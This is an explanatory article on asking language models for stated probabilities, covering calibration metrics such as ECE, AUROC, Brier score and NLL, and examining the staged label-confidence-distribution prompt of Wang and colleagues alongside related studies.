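# Asking Language Models for Probabilities in Stages: Label, Confidence, Full Distribution

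## Stated probabilities and how they are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, as does the software that companies build on the same models to sort customer messages or screen content.

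Software that uses a language model often needs a probability as well as an answer. A company that sorts messages automatically, for example, wants to know which decisions it can trust and which it should pass to a person. The simplest way to get a probability is to ask the model to write it down. A probability for one answer is a stated confidence (usually called "verbalized confidence" in the literature), and a probability for every possible answer makes a stated distribution. In *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) proposed a prompt that asks for a label, then a confidence in it, then the full distribution.

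### Where the probability comes from

A written number is one of three kinds of probability a user can get from a language model. The most direct kind is the token probability, which the model already computes. Suppose a prompt lists six emotions, lettered A to F, and stops where the answer should begin. The model's probabilities for the six letters at that point, rescaled to sum to 1, form a distribution over the emotions. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with 13 openly available models in a benchmark of 92,000 questions. A longer answer can be scored by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, or by taking their geometric mean so that length alone does not lower the score.

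An answer's token probability depends heavily on its context. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across five open models and four question-answering datasets. The answers' mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt under which the models had originally produced them.

Someone who cannot see token probabilities can estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question repeatedly. If seven replies out of ten are "sadness", the estimate is 0.7. Entropy, H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), is the usual measure of how much the replies vary, and it is zero when they all agree. Free-text answers need an extra step, since "Paris" and "It is Paris" are the same answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard remedy, semantic entropy, which groups replies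 that imply one another and adds up their shares before computing the entropy.

A model generates a stated probability such as "0.8" the same way it generates any other text, and no rule of arithmetic ties that number to the token probability of the answer. A method can also combine stated confidence with token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model express its confidence as a digit d from 0 to 9, reads the token probability P(d) of each digit, and computes the weighted average c = Σ P(d) · (d/10 + 0.05). If 7 and 8 each have probability 0.5, c is 0.80.

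### Why ask for it in writing

The simplest reason to ask a model to state its probabilities is that token probabilities are often unavailable. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reviewed the main commercial services and found that access was shrinking. Anthropic's Claude models have never returned token probabilities. Google's Gemini returned them in version 2.5 Pro but stopped with 3.0 Pro. OpenAI showed up to 20 alternatives per token in GPT-4.1, but only 5 in GPT-5.2, and only in some configurations. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists no support for token probabilities in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Users of these services can still sample repeatedly, but this can be inconvenient. Under Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* rules, for example, each request returns exactly one reply, so ten samples take ten requests.

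In October 2026 OpenAI announced the general release of its Decisions API, a service for questions with a bounded set of answers (*Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API*, 2026). It runs on GPT-6 Luna and returns probabilities as numbers in a data field, without generating text. Willison (*Release*, 2026) asked it whether a picture of two pelicans contained any mammals and got a probability of 0.0. Across 87 tasks, Chen and colleagues found the service slightly less accurate than the same model writing out its probabilities (68.6% against 71.2%), but the service's probabilities scored better. Anyone who wants a probability from Claude or GPT-6 Astra still has to ask the model for one or estimate it from repeated samples.

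Written probabilities are also useful even when token probabilities are available, because token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording, while a user normally cares about the claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, illustrated this with questions such as "Name any prime number below 208". A model that knew all 46 correct answers and chose evenly among them would give each a token probability of about 2%, although any of them would be right. A written confidence of 99% would describe its chance of being right far better.

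The same work introduced the idea as "verbalized probability". Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, each paired with the model's own success rate on that type of question, then tested its written confidences on new types. The written confidences did better than the token probabilities on questions with several right answers (mean squared error 0.220 against 0.374, where lower is better) but worse on multiplication and division (0.155 against 0.104).

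Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, note that a written confidence adds a small, constant number of tokens however long the answer is, whereas sampling generates the whole answer again each time.

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues against stated probabilities on the grounds that token probabilities give direct access to what the model has learned, while a written number relies on the model's ability to report its own uncertainty. Experiments have not settled which signal is better, partly because the result depends on how they are measured. When Kim and Kang measured token probabilities using the original prompt instead of the bare question, the better-calibrated signal changed in 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset.

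### Scoring a single confidence

How to score a written probability depends on what the model wrote. Wang and colleagues give an example from a dataset of short messages, each with one of six emotions as its correct label. One writer describes "feeling quite sad and sorry for myself" and adds "but ill snap out of it soon". The model stated probabilities of 0.8 for sadness, 0.05 each for joy, love, anger and fear, and 0 for surprise.

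If the prompt had asked only for a label and a confidence, the reply might have been "sadness, 0.8". The other 0.2 would be the chance that the label is wrong, with no indication of which other label is right. With the full distribution, a user who worries about hostile or frightened customers can add the probabilities of anger and fear, get 0.10, and decide whether that is enough to call in a person.

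A single confidence can only be compared with whether the label was right, and one message proves little: a label with a confidence of 0.8 should turn out wrong one time in five. The comparison needs many answers. A model is calibrated if, for every value c between 0 and 1,

P(label is correct | stated confidence = c) = c

Of all the labels to which it gives 0.8, in other words, 80% are right. To measure how far a model falls short, researchers sort its answers by confidence into bins B₁ to B_M and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error:

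ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers fall in a bin with an average confidence of 0.8, and 120 of them are right. That bin adds 0.2 × |0.6 − 0.8| = 0.04 to the total. The number of bins is a convention (Kim and Kang use 10, Yang and colleagues 20) and somewhat affects the result.

ECE can be zero even when a model's confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. All its answers land in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. Yang and colleagues call such an estimator perfectly calibrated "but barely informative". The problem also occurs in practice. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a constant confidence had a calibration error of 0.085 on multiplication and division, less than half that of the model they had trained (0.190).

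A second measure, AUROC, covers this gap. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ · P(c_right = c_wrong)

AUROC uses only the order of the confidences and ignores their level, while ECE measures their level but can miss whether they separate correct answers from incorrect ones. AUROC is 1 when every correct answer has a higher confidence than every incorrect one. A constant confidence produces only ties and scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

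The Brier score takes account of both. For a single confidence it is the average of (c − y)², where y is 1 if the label was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the label's true chance of being right is q, the expected score works out as

q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (c − q)² penalizes a model for stating the wrong confidence level. It is zero only when c equals q, so a model cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating. The term q(1 − q) is smallest when q is near 0 or 1, which rewards a model for distinguishing its safe answers from its doubtful ones.

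Three invented models show how the measures differ. Each is right on 700 of 1,000 questions.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 on one half (90% right), 0.5 on the other half (50% right) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 0.45 and 0.25 on the same two halves | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

The constant model and the useful one below it get the same ECE, and halving all of the useful model's numbers leaves its AUROC unchanged. The halved numbers are easier to fix than the constant ones, because doubling them restores the originals. Temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens probabilities with one fitted number, is a more general fix of the same kind.

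Real measurements show the same thing. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the token scores were mostly too low after the bare question and uniformly too high after the original prompt, and their AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Their average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308.

### Scoring a full distribution

With a number for every label, one can score a single message by looking at what the model gave to the label that proved true. The negative log-likelihood uses that number alone, and the multi-class Brier score uses all of them:

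NLL = −ln p(true label)

Brier = Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ)², where tₖ is 1 for the true label and 0 for every other

Lower is better for both scores, and the score for a test set is the average over its messages. The Brier score for a full distribution ranges from 0 to 2, while the version for a single confidence ranges from 0 to 1. With only two labels, the first is exactly double the second, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.

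If the true label of the self-pitying message is sadness, the NLL is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. The Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² + 4 × 0.05² + 0² = 0.05, where the terms are for sadness, the four other emotions given 0.05 each, and surprise. If the true label is surprise, the Brier score is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² + (0 − 1)² = 1.65, and the NLL is infinite because the model gave surprise a probability of 0.

| True label | NLL | Multi-class Brier | Squared error of "sadness, 0.8" alone |
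|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.223 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Joy, love, anger or fear | 2.996 | 1.55 | 0.64 |
| Surprise | infinite | 1.65 | 0.64 |

The single confidence receives the same penalty for every kind of mistake. The two scores for the distribution do distinguish between mistakes, but to different degrees. Lowering the correct label's probability from 0.05 to 0 changes the Brier score only slightly but makes the NLL infinite, and one such message makes the average NLL for a whole test set infinite. Anyone who computes the NLL must therefore replace zeros with some small number, and the choice affects the result. A floor of one in a million gives a penalty of 13.8 for each such message, while a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ gives 34.5.

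The results of Wang and colleagues on the emotion dataset show why it helps to look at more than one score. Before any rescaling, Claude 2 chose the right emotion for 54.9% of messages, with an ECE of 0.071 and an NLL of 1.505. Claude 3 Sonnet had similar accuracy (54.0%) and ECE (0.078), but its NLL was 2.106, which is worse than the 1.792 (ln 6) it would have scored by giving each of the six emotions equal probability. ECE in its usual form uses only the highest probability in each distribution, so it doesn't measure how the remaining probability is spread. The most likely explanation for the high NLL is that Claude 3 Sonnet too often gave the true emotion a probability at or near zero.

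Higher accuracy does not guarantee better probabilities. Among current models that write out their distributions, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 had both the best multi-class Brier score (0.232) and the highest accuracy (81.1%). GPT-6 Astra was nearly as accurate (80.1%) but had a worse Brier score (0.282). They also gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model whose probabilities they read from its tokens, up to 2,048 tokens to reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. Its average confidence rose much more than its accuracy, from 81.4% to 97.4%.

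## The three-step prompt, line by line

The stated probabilities for the self-pitying message came from a staged prompt that asks for a label, then a confidence, then a full distribution. Wang and colleagues wrote it in five short lines and adapted the wording to each dataset. The simplest version is for film reviews that are either positive or negative.

| Line | Key wording | What it requests | Effect on the reply |
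|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Give a binary sentiment label" | A label for the text | Not written out |
| 2 | "Assign a confidence score" | One probability that the label is right | Not written out |
| 3 | "Give ONLY the probability distribution" | A probability for every label | Written out |
| 4 | "no other words or explanation" | Nothing besides the probabilities | Limits the content |
| 5 | "in a format of Python dict" | A form that software can read | Sets the layout |

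### What each line does

Line 1 sets the task by giving the model the text to classify and the complete list of permitted labels.

Line 2 adds a request for a single number on a scale from 0 to 1. The number applies to "this prediction", meaning the label requested in line 1.

Line 3 contains the request for the distribution. Its capitalized "ONLY" is also the first restriction on the reply, because it rules out a separate label or confidence.

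Line 4 rules out explanations. On its own, its singular "the probability" is ambiguous, because it could mean the one confidence from line 2. Line 5 removes most of the doubt by specifying a dict, or dictionary, which is Python notation that pairs names with values inside braces, as in {'positive': 0.99, 'negative': 0.01}. This format suits a set of labelled probabilities far better than it suits a single number, and a program can load it directly.

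Wang and colleagues arranged the prompt differently for different models. For Claude 2 and Mixtral, they put everything in one message, with the text to classify at the end of line 1. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they put the five instructions in a system message, a separate field for standing instructions, and sent the text alone as the user's message. The text therefore came after all the instructions in Claude 3 Sonnet's prompt, but before the request for a confidence in the other two models' prompts. This could partly explain differences between the models' scores.

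### Where the wording came from

Wang and colleagues explain the sequence as "an order of incremental difficulty", in which each step builds on the one before. Choosing a label is easiest, stating confidence in that label is harder, and assigning probabilities to all the labels is hardest. They name two sources for the design.

The basic structure comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which compares ways of getting confidences from chat models. Its single-reply prompt asks for a best guess and the probability that it is correct. Its two-turn prompt asks for the guess alone, then requests the probability in a second message. Line 4 of the staged prompt repeats an instruction from that second message word for word. The instruction fits the two-turn dialogue because the model has already given its guess and only the probability is missing. In the staged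 prompt, the model has not yet written its label, and the same words help keep it from doing so.

The idea of guiding the model step by step comes from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Its Multi-Step prompt tells the model to break a problem into steps and give a confidence for each. Multiplying those confidences gives the overall confidence, so three steps at 0.9 each yield about 0.73. Those steps are parts of an argument, all of which the model writes out, whereas the three steps in the staged prompt describe the same judgment in increasing detail.

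Neither source had shown that asking in steps reliably helps. Xiong and colleagues compared five prompting strategies on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that none was consistently best. On GPT-4, showing the model its answer in a fresh chat and asking how likely it was to be right improved results most consistently. On GPT-3.5, the best strategy was a top-k prompt, which asks for several guesses with a probability for each.

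### Two answers that never appear

The staged prompt asks for a label and a confidence but, oddly, tells the model not to print them. If the model obeys, its whole reply is the dict, so it is hard to say what "builds on the previous one" means.

In a two-turn prompt, once the model has written a label such as "sadness", every later token depends on it. In the staged prompt, the text before the opening brace contains requests for a label and a confidence but no answers, so those requests can influence the distribution only as instructions.

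The first two lines can still have an effect. The instruction to choose in line 1 might lead the model to concentrate the distribution on one label. Line 2 establishes that numbers between 0 and 1 express confidence in a prediction. The model might also settle on a label internally before it writes anything. This can't be confirmed from the reply alone, because a model that skipped both early steps could produce the same dict.

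Models that reason before they answer can write a label and a confidence in their reasoning and still return only the dict. The three models in the 2024 study had no such reasoning stage.

### How the dict takes shape

The layout of the dict determines the sequence of steps in the reply. For the self-pitying message, the dict listed sadness at 0.8, then joy, love, anger and fear at 0.05 each, and finally surprise at 0.

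The model wrote 0.8 before any other number. Each later number could depend on the earlier ones, and less of the total remained each time. Splitting the remaining 0.2 evenly among the other five emotions would have given each 0.04. The model instead wrote the rounder 0.05 for four of them, which brought the total to 1 and left nothing for surprise. The zero may reflect a judgment that surprise was impossible, or it may only be what remained after the rounding.

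The emotions appear in the same order as in line 1 of the prompt. For a message that expresses fear, a model that follows this order has to assign probabilities to sadness, joy, love and anger before fear. If it assigns 0.3 to sadness, fear can receive at most 0.7 in a distribution that sums to 1.

A model can avoid this by choosing its own order. Wang and colleagues print an example from their dataset of 60 labels in which a user asks to turn down the speakers. The dict opens with "audio_volume_down" at 0.99, although that label comes 36th in the prompt. They abridged the example, so it may not preserve the original order. A dict that opens with the likeliest label effectively follows the staged prompt, giving the label first, then its confidence, then the rest of the distribution. We can't tell from the emotion example whether the model followed the list's order or put the likeliest label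 first, because sadness was both the first label on the list and the likeliest.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the order of the list matters. They ran Claude 3 Sonnet on the emotion dataset with five orders: the original, its reverse and three random shuffles. Accuracy was 54.0% with the original order and averaged 54.2% over all five, so the order hardly affected how often the largest entry was right. The NLL, measured after rescaling, changed more, from 2.30 to an average of 2.58, as one would expect if the order mostly affects the small entries.

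Since the label itself is missing from the reply, the user has to recover it as the largest entry:

label = argmaxₖ pₖ, confidence = maxₖ pₖ

For the self-pitying message, this gives a label of sadness and a confidence of 0.8. The method assumes that the model would have answered line 1 with the label it gives the highest probability, and line 2 with that probability. No one can check either assumption, because the output doesn't include the model's answers to those lines.

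The rule also fails when two labels tie for the highest probability, and the program then has to choose arbitrarily. In *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to write distributions over possible answers. It often gave several candidates the same probability, which they suggest is one reason for its relatively low accuracy on a set of medical cases.

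### What the 2024 study measured

Wang and colleagues tried the prompt on Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and the open model Mixtral 8x7B, all available through Amazon's cloud service. The test was zero-shot, meaning the prompts contained no solved examples and the models received no extra training for the task.

The three datasets differ mainly in the number of labels. IMDB's test set has 25,000 film reviews, each positive or negative. Emotion has 2,000 short messages with six possible emotions. Amazon Massive has almost 3,000 requests to a voice assistant, which the model must sort into 60 intents such as setting an alarm or playing music.

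The results below use a sampling temperature of 0, at which the model always picks its most probable next token. Each cell gives accuracy, then ECE before any rescaling.

| Dataset | Labels | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2 | 93.5%, 0.037 | 94.2%, 0.052 | 93.2%, 0.034 |
| Emotion | 6 | 54.9%, 0.071 | 54.0%, 0.078 | 51.4%, 0.169 |
| Amazon Massive | 60 | 73.6%, 0.145 | 79.2%, 0.111 | 68.9%, 0.153 |

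These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024, so they are weak evidence of how accurately a current model would sort the same texts. But they show that the prompt was workable. For all three models, the largest entry in the distribution was right far more often than a random guess, even with 60 labels, where guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time.

Every model was less accurate on six emotions than on 60 intents, despite having fewer labels to choose from, probably because a request to lower the volume is less ambiguous than a remark about one's feelings. Accuracy and calibration also did not go together. On IMDB, Mixtral had the lowest accuracy of the three models and also the lowest ECE. On Emotion, its accuracy was only about three points below the others, but its ECE was more than twice as high.

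Raising the sampling temperature to 1, which makes the choice of tokens more random, lowered accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than about two points.

The scores also depend on a repair procedure. Some replies contained extra text that broke the program reading them, and sometimes a model declined to assign a sentiment or emotion. In these cases, Wang and colleagues sent the prompt again, occasionally changing "no other words" to "remove other words", until resending stopped helping. They then dropped the replies that were still unusable. Few texts were lost. On Amazon Massive, Mixtral finished with 2,932 usable replies and Claude 3 Sonnet with 2,973. But a company that sends each message only once should expect more failures.

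### The missing comparison

Wang and colleagues state that their step-by-step design "empirically provides better performance", meaning higher accuracy and more structured responses, but they do not report the experiment behind this claim. They vary the sampling temperature, the order of the labels and the number of decimals. The claim may be true, but their published results do not support it because every result comes from a prompt that includes the early steps.

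A simple, fair test would have the same models classify the same texts twice, once with the full prompt and once with a version that lists the labels and asks for the distribution right away. Both versions would have to keep lines 4 and 5. Those lines are the obvious explanation for a tidier reply, and removing them along with the early steps would make their effects impossible to separate.

The test would also need enough texts. On Emotion, with 2,000 messages and an accuracy of about 54%, the standard error of a single accuracy figure is

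√(0.54 × 0.46 / 2000) ≈ 0.011

or 1.1 percentage points. A gain of one point from staging could easily be chance. On IMDB, with 25,000 reviews and 94% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.15 points, so a much smaller effect would show. Comparing the two prompts text by text would make the test more sensitive still. To judge whether replies were more structured, one would count how many were well formed at the first attempt, a figure that Wang and colleagues do not give.

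No later study appears to have made this comparison. Wang, Ma and Liu credit the 2024 paper as the first to investigate written distributions, but say that its performance relative to other written methods "remains unclear". They prompt the model to reason, propose possible answers and give them probabilities that sum to 1. They don't ask separately for a label or a single confidence, and they count the answer with the highest probability as the model's choice.

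Their results bear indirectly on the claim about accuracy. On three multiple-choice datasets, asking directly for a distribution barely lowered accuracy, so an easier first step would have had little to recover. GPT-4.1 averaged 71.4% both when it gave only an answer and when it gave a distribution. The largest loss among the four models in their main comparison was 0.8 points, for the small model Qwen3-4B. But on olympiad mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored 73.4% when it gave one answer with a confidence and 67.0% when it gave a distribution. Staging could help more on such problems, though they are very different from the classification tasks for which Wang and colleagues designed their prompt.

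Wang, Ma and Liu also tried a longer prompt that told the model to consider alternative approaches and list plausible uncertainties. It brought no improvement, and they concluded that their gains came from requiring the model to give a distribution. This is evidence against the idea that extra instructions help in general. But the longer prompt didn't test asking for a label and a confidence first, so the result doesn't show whether those steps help.

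Other researchers have left out the early steps. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) describes a method for predicting how groups of people answer survey questions. It prompts the model directly for a distribution over the possible answers and averages three replies to get the final estimate. In *SHALA-LLM* (2026), a training method for ambiguous labels, the model likewise writes each candidate class with its probability. Both papers show that a model can produce a distribution without the early steps, but neither tests whether including them would have improved it.

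### The case for going from easy to hard

The best-known argument for ordering requests by difficulty comes from a different kind of task. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that breaks a hard problem into simpler ones and has the model solve them in order. In one example, the model first works out that each trip takes 5 minutes. The next prompt contains this answer, followed by the original question, so the model can use the 5 minutes as a known quantity.

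The staged prompt lacks this mechanism, since the model never writes the label or the confidence. Its steps are also related differently, because the length of a trip is used to calculate the final answer, whereas a label can be read off a finished distribution. With K labels whose probabilities sum to 1, fixing the label and its confidence leaves K − 2 numbers to choose, which is 4 for the emotions and 58 for the voice assistant's intents. For the film reviews it leaves none, because a confidence of 0.99 in "positive" fixes "negative" at 0.01. The last step is therefore no harder than the one before it when there are only two labels, as in the version that Wang and colleagues use to explain their design.

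Protocols for questioning human experts offer another precedent. Experts who give a range for an unknown quantity tend to make it too narrow. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) studied a four-step procedure. The expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then says how likely the range is to contain the true value. In the older three-point procedure, the expert also gives two limits and a best guess, but for a confidence level fixed in advance, such as 80%.

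Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested health experts on disease rates and ecologists on populations of marine invertebrates. Across three small studies, ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time. In the two studies that compared the procedures, the four-step version reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benefit also may not come from the extra step itself, because the four-step version lets experts choose their own confidence level.

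The four-step format differs from the staged prompt in other ways too. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study of the format in natural resource management, notes that the format alone was not designed to produce a probability distribution. The format also puts the best guess after the two limits, whereas the staged prompt starts with it.

### The case against an early commitment

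Such protocols delay the best guess because people tend to keep their estimates too close to a number they already have in mind, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Someone who starts with a best guess may consider only values near it and end up with too narrow a range. Similarly, a language model that names "sadness" first might then give sadness too much probability.

Evidence from people is mixed. Welsh, Lee and Begg (2008), in *More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE)*, review earlier experiments in which an initial guess increased overconfidence in one case and reduced it in two others. In their own experiment, 36 students estimated the number of circles on a screen. Their ranges averaged 84.7 circles wide when they gave a best guess first and 100.3 when they gave only a range. The difference was in the predicted direction but not statistically significant.

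Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test, reported in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, that changed only the position of the best guess. Participants in three experiments answered questions whose answers were percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Some gave their best guess before the limits and the confidence, others after. Only one of nine comparisons showed a significant effect on accuracy, with an average error of 22.4 percentage points when the guess came first and 18.6 when it came last. In the other eight, errors were also smaller with the guess last, but by less, so guessing early may slightly reduce accuracy. The order had no effect on how well calibrated the ranges were.

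Some evidence also supports reversing the sequence. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) describes a method in which people see every possible outcome, divided into intervals, and give a probability to each interval. People who did this first considered a broader range of values when they later gave an ordinary range. A prompt based on this result would ask for the distribution first and the label last.

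Human experts remember the answer they just gave, so it can help or mislead them in the next step. In the staged prompt, the first answer the model writes is the first entry of the dict, and this commits the model to a label only if it lists its most likely label first. Requiring the model to write down its label should make it easier to detect any benefit from an easy first step and any anchoring.

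## Giving the label before the confidence

A user who wants the model to write down its label can ask for the confidence before the label, together with it, in a follow-up message or in a separate conversation. The choice matters because the model generates the confidence from the text that precedes it, which differs in each case.

### Four arrangements

The self-pitying message from the emotion dataset can illustrate all of them. To get a confidence before any answer, the user shows the model the message and the six emotions, tells it not to pick one yet, and asks how likely it is to pick the right one. The model might write 0.6. It has to base this number on the message alone, because the conversation doesn't contain a label yet. The user then asks for the emotion.

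When a prompt asks for a label and a confidence in a single reply, the model writes, for example, "sadness" and then 0.8. The label is already part of the text when the model writes the number. The request for a confidence was in the prompt when the model chose the label, so it could have affected that choice.

A two-turn prompt rules this out. The user first asks only for the emotion, and the model replies "sadness". The user then asks how likely that answer is to be right. When the model writes the number, its context contains the original message, its own reply and the new request. The chat format marks the reply as the model's.

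In the last arrangement, the user starts a fresh session, pastes in the message with "sadness" as a proposed label, and asks how likely the label is to be right. Nothing in the conversation shows where the label came from, and any reasoning behind it is missing unless the user pastes that in too.

| Arrangement | Is the label in the text before the number? | Does the chat mark it as the model's own? | Does the model choose the label knowing that a confidence is wanted? |
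|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence first | No | No label yet | Yes, if both requests share a conversation |
| Single reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two turns | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fresh session | Yes | No | No |

The staged prompt fits none of these rows neatly, because the model replies with only the dict. The word "sadness" comes before 0.8, but only as the name of an entry, and the model has to name all six emotions whichever one it rates most probable.

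### One reply or two turns

Tian and colleagues compared single-reply and two-turn prompts. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions in the validation set of TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judged whether each answer matched the reference. They tested five chat models but reported two-turn results only for gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT.

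Tian and colleagues ran both prompts in two versions, one asking for a single guess and one asking for several guesses, each with its own probability. For the second version, they scored the guess with the highest probability. The table gives the ECE.

| Dataset | One guess, single reply | One guess, two turns | Two guesses, single reply | Two guesses, two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.068 | 0.131 | 0.050 | 0.047 |
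| SciQ | 0.234 | 0.340 | 0.132 | 0.169 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.389 | 0.431 | 0.361 | 0.395 |

With one guess, the single reply was better calibrated on every dataset, and on TriviaQA its error was about half as large. With two guesses, the gap shrank on SciQ and TruthfulQA and vanished on TriviaQA.

Both prompts ask for the guess before the probability, so these results don't count for or against giving the label first. The comparison tests the combined effect of splitting the request into separate messages and telling the model in advance that a probability is wanted.

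Part of the gap could also come from less accurate answers. A prompt that asks for a probability as well as a label might change which label the model gives, and the published tables don't give accuracy for each prompt. If a model is overconfident throughout and its average confidence stays the same, a drop of three percentage points in accuracy adds 0.03 to the ECE.

After temperature scaling, the two-turn prompt was slightly better on TruthfulQA (0.245 against 0.256) but still much worse on SciQ (0.203 against 0.084). Asking the model to explain its reasoning before guessing, still in two turns, reduced the unscaled errors only a little, to 0.110, 0.323 and 0.419.

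Tian and colleagues also tried something close to a fresh session. They showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the share of "true" replies in repeated samples as the confidence. The ECE of this method was 0.164, 0.312 and 0.470 on the three datasets, worse each time than that of the single reply. But the method also measured confidence by a share of votes instead of a written number, so the separate session may not explain the worse results.

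The safest conclusion is that splitting the request can greatly affect calibration. Tian and colleagues observe that the two kinds of prompt sometimes "differ drastically" in calibration. The comparison can't establish that a single reply is generally better, because it covers only one model from 2023 and one set of wordings.

### Confidence before and after the answer

Moving the confidence ahead of the answer changes more than its position. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, argue that the two numbers estimate different quantities. Write x for the question, z for the model's reasoning and ŷ for its answer. The two quantities are

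before: P(correct | x)

after: P(correct | x, z, ŷ)

The chance that the model will solve the problem, averaged over all the replies it might give, differs from the chance that one particular reply is right.

A confidence given before an attempt can't separate a model's good attempts at a problem from its bad ones. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. The ideal confidence beforehand is 0.6 for every attempt. After each attempt, a perfect judge would give 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one. Both sets of numbers are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score is 0.24 for the first and 0 for the second.

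The ideal values also obey a simple rule:

P(correct | x) = E[P(correct | x, z, ŷ)]

The average on the right is taken over the replies the model might give, so answering should raise confidence in some cases and lower it in others, without changing the average. If average confidence does rise, either the first number was too low or the model has become more confident without good reason.

Finlay and colleagues built the distinction into training. They used two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model writes a confidence, works through the problem, gives an answer and then writes a second confidence. During training it makes 32 attempts at each mathematics problem. The first confidence earns a higher reward the closer it is to the share of those attempts that succeeded. The second is compared with the result of its own attempt, which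 is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

One of their examples shows how an answer can supply information. After two rounds of flu infection, 196 people have been infected, and the model must work out how many people each person infected per round. The correct equation, (1 + x)² = 196, gives 13. The smaller model set up the wrong equation and got about 13.5, although the problem required a whole number. It answered 14, and its confidence fell from 0.80 to 0.30.

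The averages show the same effect. On the mathematics test, the larger model's confidence before answering averaged 0.936 on problems it went on to solve and 0.912 on those it got wrong. After answering, the averages were 0.868 and 0.646, so the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.22.

Two of their comparison methods isolate the effect of position. Both train the model to give a single confidence that matches the share of successful attempts, but one puts it before the reasoning and the other after the answer. With the smaller model, AUROC on the mathematics test was 0.681 for the early confidence and 0.793 for the late one. With the larger model, the figures were 0.508 and 0.787. The larger model's early confidence nevertheless had the lower ECE (0.023 against 0.039). It was close to constant and accurate on average, but almost useless for finding mistakes.

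Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets. On the mathematics test, this made little difference to the smaller model, whose ECE was 0.024 with swapped targets and 0.028 with matched ones. On three other benchmarks, the matched version did better. On TriviaQA, for example, its ECE was 0.082, compared with 0.128 for the swapped version. These results support treating the two confidences as different quantities, at least in models trained to report both.

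In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) tested prompting without such training. Kale first asked each model to estimate its chance of solving a problem, and told it not to solve the problem. Kale then gave it the problem again to answer, and in a further prompt asked how likely the answer was to be right. The nine datasets cover factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. The last three rows of the table are averages over five open models.

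| Model | Domain | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Factual | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Factual | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
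| Open models | Factual | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
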